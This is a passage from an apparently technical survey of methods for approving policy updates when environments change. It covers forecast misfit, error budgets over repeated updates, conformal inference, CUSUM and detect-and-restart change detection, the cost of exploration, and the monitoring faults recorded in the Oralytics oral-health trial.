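The guarantee depends on η, which cannot be determined from the log because a test of fit can give only a lower bound. *Robust Inference in Locally Misspecified Bipartite Networks* (2024) mentions such a test and suggests varying the assumed upper bound to see how the conclusions change. *Functional-Specific Information Borrowing under Limited Overlap* (2026) warns that estimating the bound from the same outcomes as the forecast does not preserve the guarantee. The standard formula also assumes normal noise with a known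 variance, which importance sampling is unlikely to provide.

The part of η that covers future episodes is even harder to estimate. In the website's first five months, the candidate's performance lies exactly on a straight line, so the misfit in the log is zero. If item B then becomes fashionable and the candidate earns 0.78 in month 6 instead of the forecast 0.22, every straight line misses at least one of the six values by at least 0.224. Testing old forecasts against later episodes is a good way to choose a plausible η, but it relies on the next error resembling earlier ones.

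It is more useful to ask how large η would have to be to reverse the decision. In the earlier wild-bootstrap example, the candidate's lower bound of 0.436 was above the baseline's upper bound of 0.422. A line fitted to five months has a multiplier of 3, so misfit could lower the candidate's bound and raise the baseline's by 3η each. The decision holds only if η is below 0.014/6, or about 0.0023. Few people would trust a straight line to be accurate to within a quarter of a percentage point, so this approval is fragile.

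### Misfit that cancels

The same decision holds under much larger misfit when we forecast the difference between the policies. The lower bound on the difference was 0.078, so the candidate still passes if the misfit of the difference is below 0.078/3 = 0.026. Even if the two policies' misfits always have opposite signs, so that their sizes add up in the difference, the candidate passes as long as each is below 0.013.

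How much cancels depends on what causes the misfit. For the website's two policies,

candidate − baseline = 0.6 × (B's click rate − A's click rate).

If a holiday raises both click rates by 0.05, both policies depart from their trends by 0.05 and the difference between them doesn't change. If only B's rate rises by 0.05, the candidate gains 0.04 and the baseline gains 0.01, so the difference grows by 0.03. If B's rate rises by 0.05 while A's falls by 0.05, the candidate gains 0.03 and the baseline loses 0.03, so the difference departs from its trend by 0.06.

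Subtracting a baseline's performance from a candidate's cancels only part of a proportional change. If a holiday raises every click rate by a fifth, a candidate at 0.50 and a baseline at 0.40 move to 0.60 and 0.48, so their difference grows from 0.10 to 0.12. Their ratio stays the same, but ratios are hard to work with because importance-sampling estimates from single episodes are often zero or extreme.

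### Jumps after the last observation

If performance jumps between the last logged episode and the target, the forecast error includes the whole jump. A bias-aware interval helps only if the assumed η was large enough to allow for the jump.

Engineers can limit this risk by forecasting fewer episodes ahead. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a damaging jump in each episode, and the safety test has a 5% error rate when no jump occurs. The total risk is at most about 6% for a forecast one episode ahead. For a forecast 20 episodes ahead, it is at most about 23%, because the chance of at least one jump is about 18%. Engineers have to estimate the 1% from outside knowledge, such as how often the company redesigns its website or how often similar motors break.

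### Risk that accumulates over updates

SPIN's 5% limit covers one decision at a time. The usual way to limit the risk over many updates is to divide a fixed error budget among them. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) uses this approach. If its conditions hold at every step, the probability that no update makes performance worse is at least one minus the sum of the individual failure probabilities, even if the updates aren't independent.

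If a total error budget of 5% is split equally among 20 updates, each gets 0.25%. With normal forecast errors, the one-sided margin then grows from 1.645 to 2.807 standard errors, so a test needs about 2.9 times as much data to keep the margin the same in absolute terms. A system with no planned end can give its first update 2.5%, the next 1.25%, and so on, but later updates then become very hard to approve. The budget also assumes that each test has its stated error rate. This assumption fails when the trend curve fits poorly, and it may fail in several tests in a row because they all use the same curve.

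Small losses can also accumulate. If each update may be slightly worse than the policy it replaces, ten losses of 0.01 add up to 0.10. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) discusses this gradual decline in medical software as "bio-creep". SPIN's pseudocode avoids such a chain by comparing every candidate with the original baseline, but it could still replace a policy that earns 0.50 with one that earns 0.42 if the baseline earns less than 0.42.

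Feng proposes a method that learns how readily to approve updates. It runs several approval strategies side by side, from approving every update to always abstaining from prediction, and gives more weight to those with lower recent losses. Abstaining counts as a fixed loss, for example because a doctor then has to make the prediction. If the environment changes by no more than a known amount per period, the expected average loss stays below this fixed loss plus a chosen margin.

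In four simulations of 50 periods each, the version with 12 strategies did about as well as the best fixed strategy or better. Repeated significance tests worked well when nothing changed, but poorly when the environment shifted after each approval. On ten years of intensive-care records, blindly approving every update gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, compared with about 0.08 for both the method and the repeated tests. Feng still considers blind approval too risky, since it worked only because this environment changed slowly.

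The margin in the simulations was 60% of the loss assigned to each abstention, so the theorem allowed an average loss 1.6 times that of never predicting, although the observed results were better. The method also requires the true outcome for every case. Feng excludes software that predicts treatment effects because nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared under the other treatment, and a dosing policy has the same problem.

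### A safe average with a dangerous tail

A policy that earns 7 every day has the same average as one that earns 10 on 95% of days and −50 on the rest, so the safety condition does not distinguish between them, although a patient would. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, is one measure that does. Over the worst 5% of days, it is 7 for the steady policy and −50 for the other.

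Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate the whole distribution of a policy's returns. For any level ν, they calculate

F̂(ν) = (1/n) Σ cᵢ × 1(Gᵢ ≤ ν),

where Gᵢ is the return of logged episode i and cᵢ is the importance weight of the whole episode. This is the share of returns at or below ν, reweighted to match the candidate. Repeating the calculation at many levels gives the distribution, from which the average, the median, other quantiles and CVaR follow. In a stationary environment, the method can also put a band around the distribution that holds with a chosen probability for finite data. All bounds derived from that band then hold at the same time.

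For a changing environment, one method fits a trend to F̂(ν) at each level and forecasts it with the wild bootstrap, so the resulting band is approximate. In a simulated recommender with 1,000 logged episodes, bands that did not account for change missed the next episode's true distribution as the environment changed faster. The forecast bands were more accurate, and they widened with faster change.

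Forecasting the whole distribution of returns requires a stronger assumption than forecasting the average. For every possible level, the probability of a return below that level has to follow a curve in the chosen family, and this can fail even when the average follows a simple trend. Suppose a patient's glucose readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 mg/dL, and their average falls in a straight line by 2 mg/dL a month, from 110 in month 1. The share of readings below 70 rises from 0.4% in month 1 to 1.6% in month 5. A straight line fitted to those five months forecasts 3.4% for month 11, but the true share will be 9.1%.

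Estimating rare outcomes also requires long logs. An event that happens on 1% of days has a 37% chance of not appearing in a 100-day log. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues accordingly found that bounding CVaR required more data than bounding the median.

The method has a separate version for abrupt shifts. If a shift can change the probability of a return below any given level by at most ε, widening the band by ε in both directions keeps it valid. For example, if ε is two percentage points, an upper limit of 3% on the share of dangerous days becomes 5%. Like η, ε has to come from outside the log.

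### A baseline that deteriorates

The website's baseline click rate falls by 0.02 a month, from 0.30 in month 5 to 0.24 in month 8. A candidate with a click rate of 0.25 in month 8 would satisfy the safety condition, even if the company loses money at any click rate below 0.28.

Engineers can add an absolute requirement, such as a lower bound of at least 0.28 for any policy that runs. They then need to decide what happens when neither the candidate nor the baseline meets it. The fallback has to be acceptable in the new conditions, and it may be a clinician's review, a simpler service or a temporary shutdown. Even without a candidate, the forecast can show that the baseline is likely to fall below the requirement in month 7, which leaves time to prepare.

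### Guarantees that assume no trend

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use a model's past errors to build a set of likely values for the next outcome. The standard version assumes that the order of the observations carries no information, which rules out drift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped that assumption by adjusting the width after every outcome:

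αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

The target miss rate is α, and errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the last interval and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the next interval, and a hit narrows it slightly. If αₜ falls below zero, the interval becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss. For any sequence of data, the miss rate over T rounds therefore differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

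With the published settings, a target miss rate of 10% and γ = 0.005, this bound is 181/T. After 1,000 rounds the miss rate could still be as high as 28%. After 10,000 rounds, or 27 years of daily forecasts, it must be within 1.8 percentage points of the target. The method did much better than this worst case when Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of 12 stocks. Coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90%, while intervals without the adjustment failed badly for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

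The guarantee covers the average over time, not any one round. Starting from αₜ = 0.1, the method could miss 23 times in a row before its interval became infinitely wide. The misses might also fall in the rounds that matter most. Suppose the intervals miss 5% of the time, or in 50 of 1,000 rounds, and a company approves an update in 100 of the 1,000. If all 50 misses occur in those 100 rounds, half of the approvals rest on a wrong interval.

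The method also needs observed outcomes to learn from, but nobody observes the expected performance of a policy that isn't running. Engineers could apply the method to importance-sampling estimates, but the intervals would then cover those noisy estimates instead of ρ(π, i).

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a method that adapts to the speed of change and bounds errors over shorter periods. That bound guarantees coverage at a particular moment only if we again assume smoothness.

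Enforcing the long-run average too strictly can even make single rounds less reliable. If an ideal interval has exactly a 10% chance of missing in each round, the number of misses over a million rounds has a standard deviation of 300. The method of Gibbs and Candès may deviate from the expected number by no more than 181 misses, so it has to offset chance variation by making some intervals too wide and others too narrow. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that if the permitted deviation of the miss rate over T rounds shrinks no faster than 1/√T, an algorithm can meet the limit on any data and still, on data that don't drift, stay as close to the target in each round as ordinary conformal prediction, up to a constant factor. If the permitted deviation shrinks faster, accuracy in individual rounds must fall.

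Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, apply conformal ideas to the policy itself. SPIN either accepts a candidate or rejects it, but their method can deploy a compromise. It limits how much more often the new policy may take an action than the safe policy does:

constrained policy ∝ min(candidate, β × safe policy).

| β | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
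| 0.25 (the baseline) | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 (the candidate) | 20% | 80% |

Suppose 2% of visitors who see A complain and 10% of those who see B do, and the company tolerates complaints from at most 7% of visitors. The method starts with the safest β and estimates the complaint rate for each β by reweighting the log. It also adds an allowance in case the next visitor's loss is the worst possible. Without that allowance, the estimates would be 3.6%, 4.7%, 6.0%, 7.3% and 8.4%, so the method would choose β = 1.

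The theorem promises that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much, in relative terms, the chosen β changes when one observation is replaced. With α = 0.07, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is about 11.7%, so the 7% is close to a guarantee only when ε is very small. The promise is also an average over visitors and possible logs, so a particular group of visitors may fare worse. And it applies to exact weights, which Prinster and colleagues have to approximate in practice.

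In Prinster and colleagues' test on designing sequences of symbols, a simplified model of designing biological molecules, more than 80% of the uncontrolled policy's proposals were soon unusable. Moderate limits reduced this share and slightly improved the best designs. But the change there came from the agent's own policy, which is known exactly. They assume that the environment is stationary and say the method may need recalibration if the mix of situations shifts. If the complaint rate for B rises from 10% to 20%, the policy with β = 1 draws complaints from 11% of visitors. The safe policy may also become unsafe.

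| Method | What it promises | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN's interval (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues) | Coverage of 1 − α for one policy in one future episode, as the log grows without limit | Performance follows the chosen curve exactly, with independent noise |
| Bias-aware interval | Coverage of at least 1 − α for one policy in one future episode | The assumed η is large enough; normal noise with known variance |
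| Learning to approve (Feng) | Expected average loss no higher than the abstention cost plus a margin | Limited change per period; outcomes observed for every case |
| Adaptive conformal inference (Gibbs and Candès) | A miss rate that approaches α over many rounds | Outcome observed after each round |
| Conformal policy control (Prinster and colleagues) | Expected loss of at most α plus a stability term | A safe starting policy, bounded losses and a stationary environment |

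None of these methods promises, without an assumption about change, that a particular update will be safe in the next episode.

### Decisions a coarse trend can support

A coarse trend is most useful for small, temporary changes. On the website, engineers could forecast next month's difference between the candidate and the baseline, widen the forecast interval to allow for the trend's misfit, and report how large the misfit would have to be to reverse the decision. If it would have to be implausibly large, a one-month deployment is reasonable. The approval should expire at the end of the month unless it is renewed on the basis of a new test, so that engineers don't keep a policy indefinitely because of an old forecast.

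Deploying the candidate policy to a fraction of visitors first limits the loss if the forecast is wrong. If the candidate gets 0.06 fewer clicks per visit than the baseline over 10,000 visits, a full deployment loses 600 clicks and a 10% deployment loses 60. Assigning visitors at random also lets engineers compare both policies in the same month, without extrapolating a trend, so they can test the forecast before the company relies on it further.

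The update has to be reversible within the time it takes to notice a problem. That is easier for a website, which can restore its old policy in minutes, than for an insulin pump, which can't remove a dose it has delivered. For a patient, a forecast might support a small change in the pump's settings for a few days, with hard limits on each dose, a separate limit on low glucose and an alarm that returns control to a clinician. Using the forecast to lower a dose or schedule an early review could require less evidence than using it to raise a dose, because low glucose does harm much faster than high glucose.

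A coarse trend is a poor reason to approve a dosing rule for a year without review, or to delete the old policy and stop collecting data on its actions. Both decisions require the forecast to be right far into the future, and engineers give up the means to correct it if it is wrong.

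## Detecting change in logged data and in running systems

Engineers who approve a policy based on a coarse trend should keep the policy only while the trend continues. To find out when the trend ends, they can search a stored log for past changes, or monitor a running system and raise an alarm when they detect a change. Either way, they have to choose what to check, because one part of an environment can change while the others stay the same.

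### What can change, and what need not change with it

Engineers can monitor the inputs (which visitors arrive), the rewards, the transitions between states, a policy's performance, or which action is best. Suppose visitors to the example website now click on item A 40% of the time and on B 20% of the time, and the baseline still shows A in 80% of visits. Half the visitors are new. New visitors click on either item ten percentage points more often than average, and returning visitors ten percentage points less often.

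| Change | Baseline's click rate | Better item |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | A |
| Returning visitors grow from 50% to 80% of traffic | 0.30 | A |
| A holiday raises every click rate by five points | 0.41 | A |
| A falls to 35% and B rises to 40% | 0.36 | B |

A monitor on the baseline's performance would raise an alarm in the second and third rows, where the website has no reason to change items. It would miss the last row, where the website does have a reason to change them. Transitions can also change without a change in rewards. If visitors start leaving after two pages instead of three, the click rate per page stays the same, but clicks per visit fall by a third.

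*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for data streams. Real drift occurs when the same input now requires a different answer, and virtual drift occurs when new kinds of input appear but the right answers for the old ones still hold. Detectors that track a model's error rate are suited to real drift, while those that compare old inputs with new ones are suited to virtual drift. Comparing inputs is faster because it doesn't require waiting for outcomes, but it cannot show that the best action has changed.

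### Testing a log for a change in the optimal values

*Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) tests whether the optimal Q-function changes over time. This function, Q(a, s), is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The best action in each state is the one with the highest Q, so the best policy cannot change unless Q does. Changes in the mix of states, or in the policy that collected the data, do not affect Q.

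For a log that runs from time T₀ to T, the test has three steps:

1. For every possible change point u, estimate Q once from the data before u and once from the data after it. The test leaves out values of u near either end, where one of the two estimates would rest on very little data.
2. Measure the gap between the two estimates, multiply it by a weight, and take the largest result over all u:

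   max over u of [ √((u − T₀)(T − u)) / (T − T₀) ] × average |Q before − Q after|

3. Work out by bootstrap how large this number would get by chance, and report a change if the real value exceeds nearly all the chance values.

This is a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) statistic, a standard tool for finding change points. With one recommendation per visit, Q is an item's click rate. In the website's original five-month log, item B got 14, 12, 10, 8 and 6 clicks from 20 showings a month. Splitting the log after month 2 gives a rate of 26/40 = 0.65 before and 24/60 = 0.40 after. The gap is 0.25 and the weight is √(2 × 3)/5 = 0.49, so the product is 0.12. The split after month 3 gives the same product, and the splits after months 1 and 4 give 0.10.

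If B's rate had stayed at 50%, the weighted gap would have a standard deviation of 0.05 at every split, because the weight is chosen to make all splits equally noisy. The observed gap is 2.45 standard deviations from zero. The chance that at least one of four splits gets that far is at most 5.7%, which is borderline evidence. A straight line fitted to the same months has a slope 2.83 standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance only about 0.5% of the time. Comparing the data before and after a split is better at detecting a jump than a steady decline.

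The formula above averages the gap over the logged visits. Only a fifth of those visits showed B, and A's rate did not change, so the average is 0.12/5, or about 0.025. Li and colleagues also offer two versions that take the largest gap over all states and actions. One of them first divides each gap by its standard error. Both versions avoid the dilution but need more computation.

The bootstrap resembles the one in SPIN. At each logged step, the method subtracts the estimated Q-value from the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. It multiplies these errors by random numbers with mean zero and recomputes the statistic, 2,000 times in the simulations. The multipliers remove any systematic difference between early and late data, so the recomputed values show how the statistic varies when nothing has changed.

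Li and colleagues prove that the test's false-alarm rate approaches the chosen level as the log gains either people or time points. They assume, among other things, that every state has a single best action, better than the others by some margin. This could easily fail in mobile health, where sending a message may have no effect and so be just as good as not sending it. In simulations with a known change point, the test kept to its 5% false-alarm rate in most settings and detected gradual changes less often than abrupt ones. In one simulation, it raised too many false alarms when the tested interval began exactly at the change, because people's states had not yet settled into their new pattern.

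The test can detect a change even when the best action stays the same. The holiday in the table raises Q for both items by five points, so A remains the better choice, but with enough data the test would still detect a change.

### The Intern Health Study

To find the most recent change, the method tests a short stretch at the end of the log and extends it backwards until it detects a change. It then learns a policy only from the data after that point. Li and colleagues applied this to the 2018 Intern Health Study, in which a phone app sent activity messages to doctors in their first year of training in the United States. Each week for 26 weeks, each intern had a one-in-four chance of being randomly assigned to receive these messages. Wristbands recorded steps and sleep, and the interns reported their mood.

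The researchers learned policies from the first 22 weeks and used the last four to estimate how many daily steps each policy would produce. They analysed three specialties separately because interns with similar schedules are more likely to change at the same time. The ranges below cover two discount factors.

| Specialty | Interns | Changes found | Gain over using all the data (steps a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
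| Emergency medicine | 141 | At least one | +129 to +168 |
| Paediatrics | 211 | At least two | −42 to −112 |
| Family practice | 125 | None | 0 |

Only emergency medicine gained, although the paper's introduction gives the benefit as about 100 extra steps a day "in some medical specialties". In paediatrics, discarding the older data made the policy worse. The test results there suggested that the interns' responses changed twice and ended up much as they were before the first change, so the method discarded data that were still relevant. Correctly detecting a change is therefore not always a good reason to discard older data.

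The gains are also uncertain. They are about 2% of roughly 8,100 steps a day, and the paper reports no standard errors for them. The researchers estimated the value of the new policies without running them, using a model fitted to four weeks of data, although discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95 correspond to horizons of about 10 and 20 weeks.

### A CUSUM alarm on daily rewards

A running system needs a rule that works one day at a time. Suppose the website's click rate averages 0.34, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 0.05, and the team wants to notice a fall to 0.29. A running CUSUM adds up each day's shortfall below 0.315, the midpoint between the two levels, and returns to zero whenever the sum would become negative:

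Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + 0.315 − xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the click rate on day i. The team sets the alarm at 0.20. In this series, the true rate drops after day 3:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.070 | 0.075 | 0.130 | 0.145 | 0.180 | 0.225 |

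The alarm comes on day 10, the seventh day at the lower rate. These seven days were unusual only as a group, since even the worst was less than two standard deviations below 0.34.

A lower threshold gives an earlier alarm and more false ones. These figures come from a standard approximation for independent noise that follows a bell curve:

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay, fall of 0.05 | Average delay, fall of 0.025 |
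|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 120 days | 6 days | 17 days |
| 0.20 | 340 days | 8 days | 27 days |
| 0.25 | 940 days | 10 days | 38 days |
| 0.30 | 2,600 days | 12 days | 51 days |

Each step up in the threshold makes false alarms nearly three times rarer and delays detection of the larger fall by only two days, so a high threshold is usually worth the delay unless every extra day is dangerous. A team that monitors many series also needs a higher threshold, because with 100 independent series and a threshold of 0.25, a false alarm would come about every nine days. Correlated noise, such as a week of low clicks caused by a news story, makes false alarms more frequent than the table shows.

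Slow drift is hard to detect. If the click rate falls by 0.001 a day, the average day adds nothing to the sum until the total fall exceeds 0.025, which takes 25 days. Without noise, the sum passes 0.20 on day 45, when the rate has already dropped by 4.5 points. Teams often update the reference level from recent data to avoid false alarms, but then the drift can go entirely undetected. An average of the last ten days lags the current rate by 5.5 days, so the shortfall stays at 0.0055, below the 0.025 needed to add to the sum.

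A seasonal cycle causes the opposite problem, because the alarm goes off every autumn for a drop the team expected. The team can apply the CUSUM to the difference between the observed rate and a seasonal forecast, but this requires at least a year of data, and a new decline that begins in autumn may at first look seasonal. If the website randomly assigns some visitors to a second policy, the team can instead monitor the difference between the two policies. This removes the seasonal effects they share, but the difference is noisier if the second group is small.

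### Detecting a change and starting again

An alarm can also trigger relearning automatically. Detect-and-restart algorithms run an ordinary learning algorithm, test for changes, and restart it from scratch when they detect one. They suit piecewise stationary environments, which stay constant between sudden changes. Researchers judge them by dynamic regret, the total reward lost compared with using the best policy for each episode.

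For several years the leading method of this kind was MASTER, which Wei and Luo published in 2021. It detects change indirectly, by checking whether the learner performs worse than theory allows in a constant environment. In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) calculate that in their simplest tabular experiment (one with a finite list of states), this check could not signal a change before about 10¹⁹ episodes. They also found an error in the proof of MASTER's guarantee. The proof conditions on an event that depends on the algorithm's random schedule but still uses unconditional probabilities.

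DAL, short for detection augmented learning, handles one-step problems (bandits). Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, combine any standard bandit algorithm with a change detector and forced exploration. Like Prognosticator's bonus for randomness, the exploration ensures that the system keeps collecting data on actions that currently look bad. DAL repeats the following cycle:

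1. Play each action in a small probe set once. The set must be broad enough that any change in the rewards alters the average reward of at least one probe.
2. Let the bandit algorithm choose for the rest of the cycle.
3. After each probe, test that action's record for a shift in its mean. If the test fires, reset the bandit algorithm and clear all the records.

One of its two detectors is the generalized likelihood ratio test. It tries every way of splitting a record in two and measures how much better two separate averages fit the data than one shared average. It raises an alarm if the best split scores at least log(n^(3/2)/δ), where n is the length of the record and δ, set to 1/√T for T planned rounds, controls false alarms. With T = 50,000, item B's record of 100 showings scores about 3 against a threshold of 12.3, so the test would miss its decline from 70% to 30%. Even if the fall were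 sudden, the test would need about 80 showings before it and 80 after it, a delay of four months at 20 showings a month.

DARLING extends the idea to episodes with several steps. At regular intervals it runs an episode in which it chooses every action at random, which it uses only to detect changes. It keeps a record of rewards for each combination of state, action and step, and separate records of the next state, so it can detect changes in rewards and transitions separately.

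### What the guarantees require

If N changes occur over T episodes of H steps, in an environment with S states and A actions, DARLING's dynamic regret grows no faster than √(SAH³NT), apart from logarithmic factors. Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. With a fixed number of changes, quadrupling the number of episodes only doubles the bound on total regret, so the bound on average regret per episode halves. DAL has a similar guarantee, which roughly matches what its bandit algorithm would achieve if it were restarted at every true change.

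Both guarantees require changes to be large enough to detect and far enough apart for the algorithm to detect each one and then build a new record before the next. DARLING also needs random actions to reach every state at every step with some minimum probability.

The required gaps can be very large. The theorem for DARLING sets the initial share of probing episodes at √(SAH) / (2√T (log T)²). For a website with two types of visitor, two items and three pages per visit, this comes to about one visit in 15,000 (with natural logarithms), or four probing visits over a planned 50,000. If the detector needs 50 observations of a combination that turns up in a quarter of probing visits, it needs 200 probing visits, which would take about three million visits in total. The guarantee therefore applies only over much longer horizons than this website's 50,000 visits.

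The experiments did not meet the spacing condition either, as both papers acknowledge. In ten benchmarks of 50,000 episodes each, which averaged from about 9 to 660 changes, DARLING earned more reward than every rival under sudden changes and also did well under gradual drift. It is less clear that detection was responsible. With 8,000 combinations of state, action and step, the formula gives one probing episode in about 585 before the first restart, but the fastest setting changed every 76 episodes on average. The main comparison also omits DARLING's base learner without restarts, which would have shown how much the detector contributed.

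In DAL's linear benchmark with ten probe actions, the published formula gives a cycle of about 166,000 rounds, more than three times the length of the experiment. The version that Gerogiannis and colleagues ran in such settings also checks for change in data from the learner's own choices, which must have supplied nearly all the evidence. This version had the lowest regret, or close to it, in most comparisons, including tests on nine real datasets such as news clicks and records of COVID-19 trials.

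A separate experiment measured detection directly, using only forced probes, which must have been far more frequent than the formula prescribes. The runs lasted 50,000 rounds and had 9.3 changes on average. When DAL cycled through the probes in a fixed order, it detected 5.1 of the changes, with an average delay of 1,624 rounds. When it favoured the probes with the strongest signs of change, it detected 6.3, with an average delay of 1,030 rounds, but still missed about a third of the changes. Favouring those probes left regret about the same over 50,000 rounds and lowered it by 13% over a million.

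Slow drift was less of a problem for the learner than for the detector. At the slowest drift tested, a competing algorithm that gives old data less weight had 7.3 times DAL's regret in one reward model and 3.4 times in another, even though that algorithm was given the true amount of drift. Over a short window, a slowly drifting environment is nearly stationary, so old data remain useful. As drift got faster, the competing algorithm eventually had lower regret than DAL in two of the three reward models.

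### Changes that leave no trace

Some changes are impossible to detect from a system's ordinary operation. If the website always shows A, B's click rate could rise from 20% to 90% without changing the log. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call this dormant drift. Their example is a robot whose current task doesn't use one of its joints. The joint can weaken without any effect until a later task depends on it.

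A change is called dormant under a policy if everything the system could observe while running that policy has the same probability distribution with the change as without it. A detector with a 1% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed therefore also has a 1% chance of an alarm after a dormant change. More data from the same policy or a better test can't help, so to detect the change, the system has to try something its policy would not do.

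In Nguyen and Huynh's proposed method, the robot can make a small number of test movements, each designed to activate one mechanism. It compares the response with the predictions for a healthy and a faulty mechanism, updates the probability of each possible fault, and picks the next test by how much it should reduce expected losses relative to the resources it uses. Further tests estimate how much strength the mechanism has left. When a new task arrives, the robot uses an adjusted policy only if a lower bound on the policy's return is high enough, and otherwise switches to a fallback.

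That bound is cautious. At 95% confidence, it is 4.4 standard deviations below the predicted return, so a predicted return of 100 with a standard deviation of 10 gives a bound of 56. It is valid only if the model's predictions are well calibrated, and the method also assumes that at most one mechanism has changed. Both assumptions are easier to defend for a robot whose parts are known than for the tastes of a website's visitors.

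### The price of exploration

The website can avoid dormant changes by always showing B to a few visitors. Suppose it has 3,000 visits a month, A's click rate is 40% and B's is 20%. Once in two years, B's rate jumps to 60%, and the detector needs 80 more showings of B to detect the change. Each showing of the worse version, which is B before the jump and A after it, yields 0.2 fewer clicks on average than showing the better one.

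| Share of visitors who see B | Clicks lost to exploration over two years | Clicks lost before detection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |
| 1 in 30 | 480 | 480 | 960 |
| 1 in 10 | 1,440 | 160 | 1,600 |

Showing B to one visitor in 30 is the best choice here. If such jumps came four times as often, the best share would double, because it grows with the square root of the rate of change. DAL and DARLING also increase exploration with the square root of the number of restarts. A website that never shows B loses 600 clicks a month for as long as B stays popular.

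With patients, the losses are not interchangeable in this way. In the earlier mealtime example, the usual 7.2 units lower glucose by 360 mg/dL, and after a 15% rise in insulin sensitivity the same dose takes the patient down to 66 mg/dL. Trying a much larger dose to learn about sensitivity would be indefensible, and trying a slightly different one would reveal very little. Two doses half a unit apart differ in effect by 25 mg/dL at normal sensitivity and by 28.75 mg/dL after the rise. If glucose after meals has a standard deviation of 40 mg/dL, a study would need about 900 meals at each dose for the 3.75 mg/dL change in that difference to reach two standard errors, which would take 20 months at three meals a day.

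Every ordinary dose acts through the patient's sensitivity, so this change is not dormant. The rise in sensitivity lowers glucose after a meal by 54 mg/dL, and a CUSUM on those readings would detect it after about seven meals on average, with a false alarm about once a year. The CUSUM would not show whether the cause was sensitivity, exercise or smaller meals. Glucose near 66 mg/dL after each of seven meals is also dangerous, so the patient needs an immediate low-glucose alarm too.

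Exploration in medicine is easiest to justify when clinicians have no strong reason to prefer one option, as with the timing of a reminder. When one option is known to be worse, a team may have to accept that it will not learn from its own system whether that option improves, and look for evidence elsewhere, such as new clinical trials.

### What the Oralytics trial monitored

Oralytics is a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Its trial is an example of monitoring in practice. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* that 79 people took part between September 2023 and July 2024, each for 70 days. Twice a day, a bandit algorithm decided whether to send a prompt, and every Sunday it updated its policy using all participants' data so far. An electric toothbrush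 measured how well they brushed.

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes the monitoring system, which sorted problems into three levels. Red problems could harm participants or ruin the trial's data, for example if someone received far too many prompts or the database stopped saving. Yellow problems, such as missing sensor data, prevented the algorithm from learning or personalizing. Both triggered an immediate email to the engineers. Green problems only needed to be recorded, so that statisticians could account for them later.

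The team had also prepared three fallbacks. Every morning the system produced a schedule for the full 70 days, so a phone that missed an update could continue with its last one. If the system could not build a schedule, it sent each prompt with probability 0.5. If data were missing or malformed, the system stored them but left them out of the policy update. The trial needed all three:

| Fault | Days | People affected each day | Fallback |
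|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's server down, November 2023 | 2 | 23 | Last schedule |
| Algorithm's server down, January 2024 | 2 | 24 | Last schedule |
| Database could not be read, three occasions | 3 | 1 to 5 | Probability 0.5 |
| App data missing, two periods | 8 | 1 | Left out of updates |

Other faults came from the connections between programs. As more people joined, the algorithm exceeded a limit on requests per minute and received empty replies. Another time, the main controller did not wait long enough for the algorithm's response and sent blank schedules to some phones. Clinical staff caught this when they saw on a dashboard that few participants had prompts scheduled. Another engineering fault made the data of seven participants unusable.

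None of the published checks tested for drift. Suppose prompts at first added ten seconds of brushing but added none after a month, because participants had become used to them. Everyone would still receive a reasonable number of prompts, the sensors would still send data and the database would still save it, so no check would raise an alert. The weekly updates would adjust to the change, but slowly, because they gave old and new data equal weight.

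The trial did collect the data that a later test for drift would need. The algorithm kept the probability of a prompt away from 0 and 1, so it continued to try both prompting and not prompting. Participants also joined in small groups over several months. If prompts became less effective after a certain number of days in the trial, habituation would be a likely cause, but if they became less effective for everyone in the same week, an outside event would be more likely. With usable data from 72 participants, however, a test could detect only large changes.

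The trial also shows that a trend in a learning system's estimates can arise by chance. For one type of situation (a morning, poor recent brushing, frequent prompts and an unopened app), the estimated benefit of a prompt rose over the trial, as if the algorithm had learned that prompts worked. But when Trella and colleagues simulated the trial 500 times with no true benefit in that situation, the estimates often rose in much the same way, so the apparent learning was probably chance. In two other situations they highlight, the real estimates moved clearly away from the simulated ones. Researchers could test for drift in the same way, by simulating trials in which the effect of prompts stays constant and checking whether the real estimates changed more than the simulated ones.

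### After an alarm

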